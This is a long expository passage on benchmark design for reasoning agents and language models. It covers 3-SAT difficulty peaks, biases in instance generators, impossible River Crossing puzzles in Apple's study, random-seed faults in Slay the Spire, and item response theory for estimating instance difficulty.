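Difficulty also rises and then falls as obstacle density increases. A nearly empty grid is easy because almost any direction leads to the goal. A nearly full grid is also easy if the solver may answer "infeasible", as in REASONING GYM's shortest-path task, because walls enclose the start within a few cells and the search ends quickly. Searches take longest at intermediate densities. Computer scientists have studied this pattern most closely in 3-SAT, a logic problem.

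### The peak in random 3-SAT

A 3-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and m clauses. Each clause specifies a value for each of three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its specified value. The problem is to determine whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. A program generates a random formula by drawing its clauses at random, and the usual difficulty parameter is the ratio α = m/n.

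Each clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, namely those that get all three of its variables wrong. A random formula therefore has, on average,

2ⁿ × (7/8)^(αn)

satisfying assignments. This average shrinks toward zero as n grows if α is above ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. In fact most formulas become unsatisfiable well before that, at a ratio of about 4.267, according to Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* The average is misleading because a minority of formulas have enormous numbers of solutions. With 75 variables and 320 clauses, it is about 10,000 satisfying assignments per formula, yet roughly half of the formulas have none.

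The hardest formulas for search programs are also near this ratio. *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) explains why. A backtracking program sets one variable at a time and retreats when it hits a contradiction. When a formula has few clauses, it has many solutions, and the program soon finds one. When it has many clauses, contradictions appear after only a few choices, so the program can discard most possibilities early. Near this ratio, many assignments satisfy almost every clause but differ widely from one another, and the program follows one nearly to the end before it finds the contradiction and has to back up.

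Cheeseman and colleagues found the same pattern in other problems, including graph colouring, where linked points in a network must have different colours. Earlier researchers had reported that colouring was "almost always easy", which Cheeseman and colleagues attributed to test graphs that rarely fell near the boundary. They had also misjudged difficulty themselves, since a few simplification rules reduced all of the "hard" graphs they had carefully built by hand to trivial cases. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, similarly concluded from large-scale experiments that random logic formulas often seem surprisingly easy, but that the right parameter values produce hard ones.

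The ratio still does not determine how hard a particular formula is. Gent and Walsh (1994) found regions away from the peak where formulas are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard.

### Hard for which solver?

The 3-SAT difficulty peak applies to programs that search. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested whether language models show the same peak. They generated 320 formulas with 75 variables at each of five clause-to-variable ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. The typical number of decisions made by MiniSat, a standard solver, peaked sharply near 4.26. The language models showed no such pattern and tended to call every formula satisfiable.

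A model that always answers "satisfiable" is right about nearly all formulas at a ratio of 3.5. At 5.5 it is wrong about nearly all of them, because the formula for the average shows that fewer than 5% can be satisfiable. Difficulty keeps rising with the ratio for this model, while for MiniSat the formulas at 5.5 are easier than those at 4.26. To stop a constant answer from earning credit, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of almost identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and counted a success only when a model judged both correctly.

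Hazra and colleagues did find a dip in the middle. They presented formulas with at most ten variables as menus, where each diner likes some dishes and dislikes others. The model had to find an order that suited everyone or report that none existed. Most models did well at low and high ratios but fell to about 10% in the hard region between them. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored higher in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones. The other models also did better on formulas with more solutions, but the number of solutions hardly affected R1.

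These results don't necessarily conflict. Hazra and colleagues scored answers to small problems, while Zhang and colleagues used much larger ones and compared the number of decisions MiniSat made with the number each model reported making. Zhang and colleagues regard the reported numbers as a by-product of the generated text, not a record of any real search. It would be unsafe to assume that a solver's difficulty scale holds for a language model. For example, a fast algorithm solves formulas with two variables per clause at any ratio, but most of the models that Hazra and colleagues tested still did worse around a ratio of 1, where satisfiable formulas give way to unsatisfiable ones.

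### Drawing forwards and building backwards

A generator can draw parameters at random and accept whatever comes out, or it can start from a solution and work back to a problem. Either method affects which instances are common.

Drawing a parameter uniformly is not neutral, because the result is uniform only in the units the designer chose. Suppose a generator draws the side of a square maze uniformly from 3 to 25. The number of cells then ranges from 9 to 625, but just over half of the mazes have 196 cells or fewer. If the generator drew the number of cells uniformly instead, most mazes would have more than 196 cells.

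Uniform draws can also fill a test with problems that a shortcut solves. The logic puzzles in *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) are written in ordinary sentences, and a random puzzle has a close to 50% chance of being satisfiable only within a narrow band of parameter values. Outside that band, an agent can usually guess the answer by counting sentences and nouns. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) recommends drawing problems from this critical region for that reason. Models trained on problems near it did better on the full range than models trained on problems from the entire space.

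Building a puzzle backwards from its solved state guarantees a solution but sets only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. A cube scrambled with k turns can always be solved in k turns by reversing them, and sometimes in fewer, because later turns can partly undo earlier ones. No position of the ordinary 3-by-3-by-3 cube needs more than 20 turns, so even a 50-turn scramble can be solved in 20 or fewer.

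A subtler bias arises when a problem has several solutions. Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues (2000), in *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances*, discuss an obvious way to make satisfiable 3-SAT formulas: choose a hidden assignment, then draw random clauses and reject any that it violates. Every satisfiable formula can come out, but not with equal probability. For a given number of clauses, each hidden assignment is equally likely, and each leads to any formula it satisfies with the same probability. A formula's total probability is therefore proportional to its number of solutions:

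P(formula) ∝ number of satisfying assignments

If half of the satisfiable formulas had one solution and half had nine, building backwards would produce the second kind 90% of the time. Achlioptas and colleagues report that formulas built backwards are much easier for Walksat, a program that starts with a guess and repeatedly changes single variables, than satisfiable formulas of the same size picked out from random ones. But picking them out requires a solver to establish which formulas are satisfiable, so the test can't include any that solver can't solve.

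Their alternative starts with a complete Latin square, a grid in which no colour repeats within a row or column, and erases some of the cells for the solver to fill in again. The same counting argument applies, since a partly erased square with many completions can come from many complete squares, but the method still produces many hard problems.

Both Walksat and a backtracking solver needed the most work when the generator erased an intermediate share of the cells, and erasing more made the problems easier. Squares with few blanks are easy because nearly every missing cell has only one possible colour, while those with many blanks have so many solutions that a program soon finds one. The hardest squares occur where the share of cells with a forced colour drops sharply from nearly 100% to nearly zero. The peak also shifts slightly with the size of the square, so the same percentage of blanks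 can produce different difficulty at different sizes.

### Deliberately unusual levels

Deliberately changing the parameters can show what an agent has learned to rely on. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained agents to find a goal in a grid world where they could see only a few tiles around them. Moss is common near the goal and lava far from it, so a good agent follows the moss. The generator places the start at the median walking distance from the goal, which avoids the one-step mazes of the toy example and keeps difficulty fairly consistent for a given layout size and style.

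Besides 2,048 ordinary held-out levels, the team built two kinds of unusual ones. The 216 "Hardcore" levels measure 45 by 45 tiles, nine times the area of the training levels, and are challenging even for people. The 448 "edge cases" have between a half and a fifth of the usual density of moss, and half of them also have two to five times the usual density of lava. The table gives the share of levels that agents solved, averaged over five training runs:

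| How the agent trained | Ordinary levels | Edge cases | Hardcore |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 512 levels from the generator | 77% | 40% | 13% |
| On levels with randomly placed tiles | 49% | 46% | 16% |
| On the 512 levels plus similar new ones (DRED) | 95% | 87% | 46% |

The edge cases nearly halved the first agent's success rate and barely changed the second agent's average. The second agent's average is imprecise because its success rate varied by about 25 points between training runs, but the first agent's fall is clear. The first agent had probably learned to use moss as a guide, while the second had trained on levels where moss was not a useful guide. The change in tiles would make no difference to a program with the whole map, because moss only replaces plain floor and lava only replaces wall, which leaves the shortest route the same.

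However, the tiles may not account for the entire fall. The generator builds each layout by extending a small sample pattern, and the edge cases use 14 patterns that do not occur in the training levels. To isolate the effect of the moss, an evaluator would have to keep the layouts the same and change only the tiles.

### Easy and hard settings in text problems

Stojanovski and colleagues tested language models from early 2025 and before on an easy and a hard configuration of REASONING GYM's generators. OpenAI's o3-mini did best on the hard versions with an average of 63.5%, followed by DeepSeek R1 with 59.5%. Four categories stood out for how far the scores of these two models fell:

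| Category | Drop for o3-mini | Drop for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 71.9% | 61.8% |
| Graphs | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| Geometry | 33.1% | 11.8% |
| Algorithms | 25.6% | 27.9% |

Stojanovski and colleagues call this a "difficulty cliff" and take it as a sign that the models' skills are shallow. But a steady decline between the two settings would give the same two scores, so a cliff can't be inferred from them. The code category contains only two generators, so its large drop may not hold for code problems in general. In geometry, the same change of settings lowered o3-mini's score by almost three times as much as R1's.

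The configurations do not consistently separate easy puzzles from hard ones. Ordinary Sudoku has 30 to 50 blanks in both the easy and hard versions. The 4-by-4 version has 8 to 12 blanks when easy and 6 to 10 when hard, so the "hard" puzzles tend to have fewer cells to fill in. In Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, the easy range is 1 to 50 moves and the hard range is 25 to 50, so the easy set can include puzzles as long as any in the hard set.

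Even where the hard version is clearly harder, it may be harder for an unintended reason. Hard mazes have about 25 times as many cells as easy ones, but the distance setting rises only from 5–10 to 10–15. A model that fails on hard mazes may be struggling to read a large grid written as text, not to plan a route. Increasing the distance while keeping the grid the same size would help separate the two causes.

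*BeyondBench* (2025), another set of generated text problems, varies two 3-SAT parameters separately. It uses 4 to 12 variables and clause-to-variable ratios from 2.5 to 4.5, so it mostly stays on the side of the peak where more clauses mean harder problems. A computer can check all 4,096 assignments of 12 variables almost instantly, so the peak matters little to it at these sizes. But the settings greatly change the chance of guessing correctly. If every clause has three variables, a random assignment satisfies a formula with 4 variables and a ratio of 2.5 about 26% of the time, and one with 12 variables and a ratio of 4.5 about 0.07% of the time.

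The number of variables is a more dependable control for language models, but how hard a given number makes the problem depends on the other settings. Zhang and colleagues found that the twelve models they tested, including GPT-5, had very limited success on 3-SAT, particularly above 25 variables. With two variables per clause instead of three, GPT-5 and several other reasoning models still judged most pairs correctly at more than 50 variables.

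## Unsolvable, trivial and mis-seeded instances

A generator can produce instances that nobody can solve if its difficulty parameter is too high, or instances that take no skill if it is too low. Either kind narrows the range of scores agents can get. Faults in how a generator uses its seeds are harder to notice because each instance may look fine on its own.

### How faulty instances shrink a gap

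Suppose no agent can solve a fraction u of the instances, and every agent solves a fraction t, even by random play. An agent that solves a share p of the rest scores

score = t + (1 − u − t) × p

If a fraction u of the instances is unsolvable and a fraction t is trivial, every agent's score lies between t and 1 − u, and the gap between any two agents is multiplied by 1 − u − t. For example, if u is 20% and t is 30%, an agent that solves 90% of the remaining instances scores 75%, and one that solves 60% of them scores 60%. Their 30-point gap on those instances becomes a 15-point gap in the overall score.

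The smaller gap is also harder to distinguish from luck. If the agents play separately drawn instances, with one attempt per instance, the evaluator needs about five times as many instances to detect it as reliably as the larger one. Having both agents play the same instances reduces this to a little over twice as many, because each faulty instance gives both agents the same result.

Random play rarely solves an instance every time, so in practice the floor is its average success rate. A fixed routine can also produce a high floor. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded a model's successful actions on computer tasks and had a small script repeat them without using any input from the screen, much as the Brute did in Atari games. According to AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a write-up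 of D'Oro's talk, the script scored 71.1% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, and the model scored 70.6%. Such scripts had little success on a new benchmark that varied the data, appearance and starting screen.

Faulty instances mislead most when they are all at one end of a difficulty scale. Every agent's score then drops to zero at the same setting, which looks like a limit on the agents' ability.

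### The River Crossing dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In each puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, and near that point the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles grew. They concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises.

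In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat with k seats. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The boat had two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for four or more.

With three seats, six or more pairs can never get across. The same limit applies to a similar puzzle, in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries. According to *LLM+AL* (2025), John McCarthy noted in 1998 that five of each can cross in a boat for three, but not six. Efimova gives a proof in *River Crossing Problems* (2018). The result carries over to actors and agents because, wherever there is an agent, every actor present must have their own agent there, so actors cannot outnumber agents. Any solution for six pairs would therefore also get six missionaries and six cannibals across, which is impossible.

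In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that the original experiments included these impossible puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure, so even a model that correctly replied that no solution existed would have scored zero. Lawsen writes that this happened but gives no examples from River Crossing.

Lawsen also objected to the results on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the solver moves a stack of N disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows at most 12 disks. A 13-disk puzzle is solvable, but its solution is too long for the model to write out in full within that limit.

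This limit does not explain the earlier failures, because most models failed before nine disks and the answer for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen argues that the models deliberately cut long answers short, and quotes one output that includes this explanation. When Lawsen asked four models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they did very well, though in few trials. Writing the program shows that a model knows the standard method, but not that it can carry out hundreds of moves without an error, which the original test required.

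In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs and Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They did not acknowledge that the larger crossings were impossible, and wrote only that a boat for four would change the structure of the puzzle. They defended their conclusion with these results:

- In River Crossing, most models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.
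- In the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any length limit.
- Giving the models the solution method did not help in Hanoi or in Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used only solvable crossings. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with four seats. It struggled most with four or five pairs and three seats, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

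The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. No actor ever leaves their own agent, so the rule about rival agents never matters, and 100 pairs cross in 197 trips by repeating the same two steps. Replacing impossible puzzles with these makes the largest ones nearly trivial. Gemini's easy success with three pairs and two seats is more informative, because most of the models in the original study failed at that size. It shows that not all reasoning models of the time shared that failure.

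Gemini still failed Tower of Hanoi consistently from about eight disks when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked it for only a few moves at a time, so the length of a single answer cannot be the whole explanation. Occasional errors may explain much of the failure, since a model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete five disks in 73% of attempts and eight disks in only 8%. But a constant error rate would not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten.

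The zeros for six or more pairs are therefore not evidence about the models. The failures on smaller crossings, on Hanoi and on Checker Jumping are still valid findings about particular models from early 2025, but a sharp fall in whole-puzzle accuracy does not by itself show that reasoning broke down at that size.

### Checking that a solution exists

A *reachability check* would have caught the impossible crossings. In a maze, the program marks the start cell, then every cell that can be entered from a marked one, until it finds no more. If the goal is still unmarked, the maze has no solution. The same procedure works for a puzzle if each "cell" is a complete arrangement of the pieces. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat is on one of two banks, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, which a computer can search in a fraction of a second.

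Efimova proved that four missionaries and four cannibals cannot all cross in a two-seat boat. Of the 26 allowed arrangements, four are isolated and the rest form two separate groups of 11, with the start in one and the finish in the other. Before testing any models, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which extends the Apple team's puzzle data, established which combinations of pairs and seats were solvable.

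Each arrangement must record everything that affects the available moves. In a maze with locked doors, standing in a corridor with a key is a different arrangement from standing there without one. Ten keys can multiply the number of arrangements by 1,024, so a full search soon becomes impractical. An *exact solver*, such as a 3-SAT solver, is more practical because it rules out large groups of possibilities at once. Given enough time, it returns either a solution or a proof that none exists.

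For harder problems, designers can give a planner a fixed time limit and record whether it solved the instance, proved it impossible or ran out of time. Suppose it solves 900 of 1,000 instances, proves 40 impossible and leaves 60 undecided. The highest possible score on the full set is then between 90% and 96%. Counting the undecided instances as impossible would hide this uncertainty.

A *recorded solution* from any source proves that an instance is solvable, because the simulator can replay the actions and confirm that they win. Generators that build a puzzle backwards from its solved state produce such a recording without extra work. No number of failed attempts can prove that an instance is impossible.

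In more realistic tasks, the instructions, the data and the scoring program also have to agree. DigiWorld, a benchmark that D'Oro and colleagues built from 15 simulated mobile apps, combines task templates with different contacts, themes and starting screens. Its software rejects combinations that don't work and has verified more than 3.2 million that do. AI Engineer gives the example of an instruction to pay someone who isn't in the contact list.

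The effect of a single bad instance depends on how the evaluator combines the results. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* scores a program by its worst result across 5 to 50 seeds, so one unwinnable level could decide every program's score. If one level in 100 were unwinnable, a set of 50 would contain at least one about 39% of the time.

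### What a weak filter throws away

Generating candidates and discarding those that fail a test is called *rejection sampling*. If the test is whether a particular solver succeeds, the filter also removes solvable instances that are too hard for it, as with 3-SAT formulas. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 candidates:

| Kind | Candidates | Kept by the solver | Agent A solves | Agent B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
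| Easy | 600 | 600 | 95% | 95% |
| Medium | 200 | 140 | 70% | 90% |
| Hard | 100 | 10 | 20% | 80% |
| Impossible | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

On the 900 solvable instances, A scores 81.1% and B scores 92.2%, a gap of 11.1 points. Including the impossible instances would reduce the gap to 10 points. Filtering with the solver reduces it to 4.5 points, assuming the instances it solves within each kind are a random sample. The filter distorts the gap more than the impossible instances it was meant to remove, because it also removes nine tenths of the hard instances, where the agents differ most.

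Using the tested agents as the filter has a similar effect. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a comparison that began with 20 environments. Every tested agent failed the same ten, and eight of the others formed the pool for comparing agents. Dropping the ten is reasonable for ranking these agents, since an environment they all fail does not help rank them. But the resulting failure rates don't measure performance on the original 20, and a better agent would get no credit for solving any of the ten.

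Designers can reduce the bias by trying several different solvers and spending more time on the instances that remain undecided. They can also keep any that are still undecided as a separate test set, where a single success by any agent would prove that an instance is solvable.

### The search for an unwinnable game

Solvability is much harder to establish in a game with chance and hidden information. In Slay the Spire, a player climbs a tower, fighting monsters with a deck of cards and adding to it along the way. A 64-bit seed determines all the randomness, but the player can't see what is coming.

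*Is Every Game of Slay the Spire Winnable?* (Forgotten Arbiter, 2020) points out that calling every game winnable can mean either that every seed has some winning sequence of decisions or that a perfect player without advance knowledge would always win. In Minesweeper, for example, someone who knows where the mines are can win on any seed, but even a perfect player without that knowledge sometimes has to guess.

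A recorded win shows only that some sequence of decisions wins on that seed. An agent that does not know the seed in advance can at best match a perfect player's win rate, which may be well below the share of winnable seeds. Nobody can compute that rate for a game as complex as Slay the Spire, so Forgotten Arbiter instead looked for a seed on which every sequence of decisions loses.

The search started from a proof that one fight can be unwinnable. At the highest difficulty, the character Silent can use her starting cards to deal at most 110 damage to the monster Lagavulin before it reduces her attack damage to zero. Lagavulin always has at least 112 health. A seed is therefore unwinnable if it forces this fight on floor 6 and offers nothing useful beforehand.

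Forgotten Arbiter estimated the probability that a seed is unwinnable at about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ by multiplying rough probabilities for each piece of bad luck. At that rate, about 6,000 of the 2⁶⁴ seeds would be unwinnable. A search would have to examine around 3 × 10¹⁵ seeds on average to find one, and Forgotten Arbiter's search covered only several billion.

The search program looked for somewhat milder bad luck and returned fewer than one seed in 50 million. Forgotten Arbiter played these by hand and, after failing a seed a couple of times, posted it as a challenge to other players. None turned out to be impossible. On the hardest, 1Z21MCW, Lagavulin has 113 health and the Silent can only just kill it. Forgotten Arbiter thought two more points of health might have made the seed unwinnable, but a player called Peebs won the entire game on it. A filter based on one expert's first few attempts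 would have rejected seeds that other players later solved.

### Repeated instances and changing seeds

Different seeds can produce the same instance even when the generator has many possible layouts. In *Correlated randomness in Slay the Spire 2*, tckmn (2026) explains that C#'s standard random-number class, System.Random, uses only the absolute value of its seed. A maze generator that passes its instance seed directly to this class will therefore build the same maze from 7 and −7. A test on the 101 seeds from −50 to 50 would contain only 51 different mazes, and its error bars would be too narrow if the evaluator treated all 101 as independent. An agent trained on the positive seeds would already have seen the mazes that the negative seeds produce.

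To find duplicate instances, the evaluator has to compare the instances themselves, because different seeds can generate the same layout and a comparison of seed lists would miss it. One way is to compute a short fingerprint of each layout and look for matches within the test set and between the test and training sets.

The opposite fault occurs when one seed produces different instances. tckmn notes that the desktop and mobile versions of the first Slay the Spire built different runs from the same seed because their standard libraries generated random numbers differently. A library update could have the same effect. Two research groups could then report results on "seeds 1 to 100" despite testing different instances, and a recorded solution might no longer work.

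Designers can reduce this risk by including the random-number algorithm in the generator's own code. Saving the finished instances, as Deveci and colleagues did for ArgGYM, also protects against changes elsewhere in the generator. If the game's rules can change, the evaluator needs to save the game version too, since an update may make the same map easier or harder.

### Linked random streams

Large games usually draw random numbers from separate streams so that, for example, an extra draw during a fight doesn't change the cards the player finds later. Separate streams also help when two agents need to face the same events. The streams must be unrelated for this to work properly.

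Forgotten Arbiter showed in *Correlated Randomness in Slay the Spire* that the first Slay the Spire started many of its random number streams from the same seed, so they produced the same numbers. A first draw below 0.25 in the monster stream made the first fight a Cultist, and a first draw of 0.15 or more in the event stream put an event in the first mystery room. Since the two draws were equal, any other first opponent guaranteed an event in that room.

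This also weakens the estimate of 6,000 unwinnable seeds, which was made by multiplying probabilities as if each piece of bad luck were independent. Card rewards and potion drops came from linked streams, so the true number could be higher or lower.

Slay the Spire 2 tried to avoid the problem by adding a different fixed number to the seed for each stream. But System.Random prepares its output using only subtraction, with results wrapped around at m = 2³¹ − 1. If S is the absolute value of the stream's seed, the first output is therefore

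r(S) = xS + y (mod m)

where x and y are constants. For two streams whose starting values differ by d,

r(S + d) − r(S) = xd (mod m)

The difference is the same whatever the value of S, so anyone who knows the first output of one stream can work out the first output of the other. (If adding the fixed number carries the seed past zero, the absolute value reverses the relationship, and the sum of the outputs is constant instead.)

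Tckmn discovered the link by accident while searching for seeds with a particular combination of cards. The program found many, but none when tckmn also required a particular one of the game's two starting areas. The link also affected ordinary play, where a supposedly random choice from ten curses gave Debt about 54% of the time in one starting area. Players could not obtain the card Rebound in single-player games. The first fight dropped a potion 76% of the time in one area and 4% in the other.

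Checking one feature at a time could easily miss such a fault. The two areas were equally likely, so the potion rates averaged to an unremarkable 40%. In a benchmark, links like these change how often problems occur together. Two setbacks that each affect 10% of instances should coincide in 1% if they are independent, but linked streams could make them coincide in anywhere from 0% to 10%. The test could then contain too many very hard instances or none, and an agent could learn to predict events the designers meant to be unpredictable.

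Tckmn published the analysis on 15 June 2026. Four days later, the game's developer, Mega Crit, released *Major Update #2* (2026), which confirmed the fault and replaced the random-number generator with a modern one, xoshiro256**. Old seeds are therefore unlikely to reproduce the same runs. Mega Crit also published plots of the draws for the starting area and the curse. Before the change, the points for 10,000 seeds formed a clear pattern, and afterwards the points were evenly spread. Benchmark designers can make the same plot for any two streams, but it will reveal only links between the draws they compare.

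## Measuring instance difficulty and tuning a generator to it

Passing these checks shows that an instance is sound, but not how hard it is. A designer can measure difficulty by recording how much work a solver does or how often reference agents succeed, or by fitting a statistical model that estimates every agent's ability and every instance's difficulty together.

### Solver effort and pass rates

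Measuring solver effort takes little compute and doesn't depend on which agents are available. For a maze, a program can count the steps on the shortest route or the cells it searches. But as with random 3-SAT, these counts may not reflect how hard a maze is for language models.

Solution length can even fall as puzzles get harder. For *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) built generators for 15 types of puzzle in English and Korean, and tuned each to three levels of difficulty by testing the language model Gemini 3 Flash. In one type, the model follows a chain of family relations and gives the Korean word for the relative at the end. The easy chains have four or five links and the hard ones two or three, yet accuracy falls from 77% to 31%. The hard puzzles hide the chain among 112 irrelevant remarks instead of 15, and more often need words that differ subtly in meaning. In seven of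 the 15 types, the obvious measure of size does not grow from easy to hard.

A maze's pass rate directly measures how often agents solve it, but the rate depends on which agents tried. A maze with a 30% pass rate may be hard, or the agents tested on it may be weak. If different agents attempt different mazes, the rates aren't comparable, because a maze that only strong agents attempted will look easier than it is.

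### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by putting agents and instances on one scale. It gives each agent an ability θ and each instance a difficulty b, and predicts

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The *discrimination*, a, sets how sharply success depends on ability. An agent one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3. If a is near zero, success is mostly luck, as when an agent must choose between two identical corridors.

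The simplest version, the Rasch model, sets a to 1 for every instance. Fuller versions add a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for instances that even excellent agents sometimes fail. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses all four parameters for software tasks.

Suppose a generator makes easy mazes with b = −1 and hard ones with b = 1, and a is 1 for both. Agents A and B each play 20 mazes and solve 12. A's draw contains 16 easy mazes and four hard ones, while B's contains four easy and 16 hard. The most likely ability is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. For A, this means solving

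16 / (1 + exp(−(θ + 1))) + 4 / (1 + exp(−(θ − 1))) = 12

which gives θ ≈ −0.19. Swapping the 16 and the 4 gives θ ≈ 1.11 for B. On an equal mix of mazes, A would solve about 46% and B about 71%, although their raw scores were both 60%. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, so the gap in ability is about 1.9 standard errors. Twenty mazes each are barely enough to establish that B is better.

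When every agent plays the same instances equally often, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as their total scores, because its ability estimates depend only on those totals. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of agents on software security, notes this about its own fit, in which every agent attempted all 250 tasks four times. The fit still put task difficulty and agent ability on a common scale. On that scale, 66 tasks were above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that its predicted chance of success on each was below 50%.

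Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer item response theory to failure rates because difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are, as well as how many fail. But they fit the Rasch model. If every AI model attempts every question equally often, the Rasch model ranks questions exactly as failure rates do, apart from a correction for guessing on multiple-choice questions. Only the spacing between questions changes. Which models failed matters when the fit also estimates each question's discrimination, or when agents attempt different questions.

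### What data the fit needs

The fit needs a table of which agents succeeded on which instances, and shared instances must link every agent to the others, either directly or through other agents. Without a link between two agents, the fit can't show whether one did better because it was stronger or because its instances were easier. This will happen in a procedural benchmark that gives every agent fresh seeds. The designer can avoid it by including some shared instances, or by estimating one difficulty for each generator setting instead of each instance.

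The agents also need to span a range of ability. If every agent solves an instance, the data show only that it is easy, and its best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity unless the fit includes a prior assumption about plausible values. Sun and colleagues therefore chose 12 language models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters, spread across a public ranking, and gave each up to 32 attempts per question.

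Sparse data can also make difficulty estimates unreliable. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, fitted a model to results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks, with an average of only 1.2 attempts per observed agent-task pair. They warn that an error in an agent's estimated ability can distort the estimated difficulties of the tasks it attempted. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, so they also had to choose a zero point, and they set the average ability to zero.

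Different leaderboards rarely test the same agents, but their agents often share a language model or scaffold. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an agent's ability as the sum of one part for the language model and one for the scaffold. This predicted held-out results almost as well as estimating a separate ability for every agent. But it assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally, which the results of Hardy and colleagues contradict.

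After the initial fit, adding a new instance takes fairly little work. Sun and colleagues hold the panel's abilities fixed, have the panel attempt it, and choose the difficulty at which the expected number of successes matches the actual number.

### Predicting difficulty before anyone plays

Even a few attempts can be expensive, since one run of an agent through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, typically costs $350 to $500. Ge and colleagues tried to predict the difficulty of new tasks from their content instead. They fitted the Rasch model to existing results, then trained a linear regression to predict difficulty from numerical features of each task. Some features came from a language model's internal representation of the text, and others from a language model's ratings of, for example, how much specialist knowledge the task needs. Combining the predicted difficulty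 with an agent's known ability gives an estimate of that agent's chance of success on a task that no agent has attempted.

The table shows how well this separated successes from failures on held-out tasks. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Benchmark | Agent's average success only | With task features | With difficulty fitted to the actual results |
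|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

When its training data included no tasks from the benchmark, the regression scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO with the best features, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 without them.

Krsteski and Meyer object that a predictor can also raise its AUC by identifying which agents are strong. Across their 17 benchmarks, assigning every task the same difficulty still gave an AUC of 0.715. The first column of the table already accounts for this, so the gains Ge and colleagues report are real, but a figure like 0.84 overstates the quality of the difficulty estimates. Krsteski and Meyer instead compared the predicted order of task difficulty with the fitted order. Their own predictor, which used different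 features, had a rank correlation of 0.399 on familiar benchmarks and 0.225 on unseen ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations are high enough to sort candidate tasks roughly, but too low to label the difficulty of an individual task.

Large errors in predicted difficulty may also point to faulty tasks. Agents solved one SWE-bench Verified task only 9% of the time although its predicted difficulty was about average, and an OpenAI audit had flagged it for missing information. This is a single illustrative case, so it isn't enough to estimate how often large errors would flag sound tasks.

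Difficulty should be easier to predict for a maze generator, because the designer can compute the route length and the number of dead ends exactly, and can generate as many training examples as the panel has time to play.

### How noisy difficulty labels are

All of these estimates depend on a limited number of attempts, and a small error can move a problem into or out of a category such as "hard". In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) investigated a claim that some problems remain unlearnable for a language model even though it occasionally solves them in training. They trained a small model five times on 1,023 maths problems and counted a problem as hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts.

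With 32 attempts per problem, the lists of hard problems from different training seeds had an average overlap of 0.751, measured as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. When Chakma and colleagues tested one fixed set of weights twice, the overlap was only 0.798. Resampling answers from the same weights therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between training seeds (0.202 out of 0.249).

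The binomial distribution explains why. Let p be the model's true success rate on a problem. With 32 attempts, the problem gets the label "hard" if the model succeeds at most three times, which has probability

q(p) = Σ C(32, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

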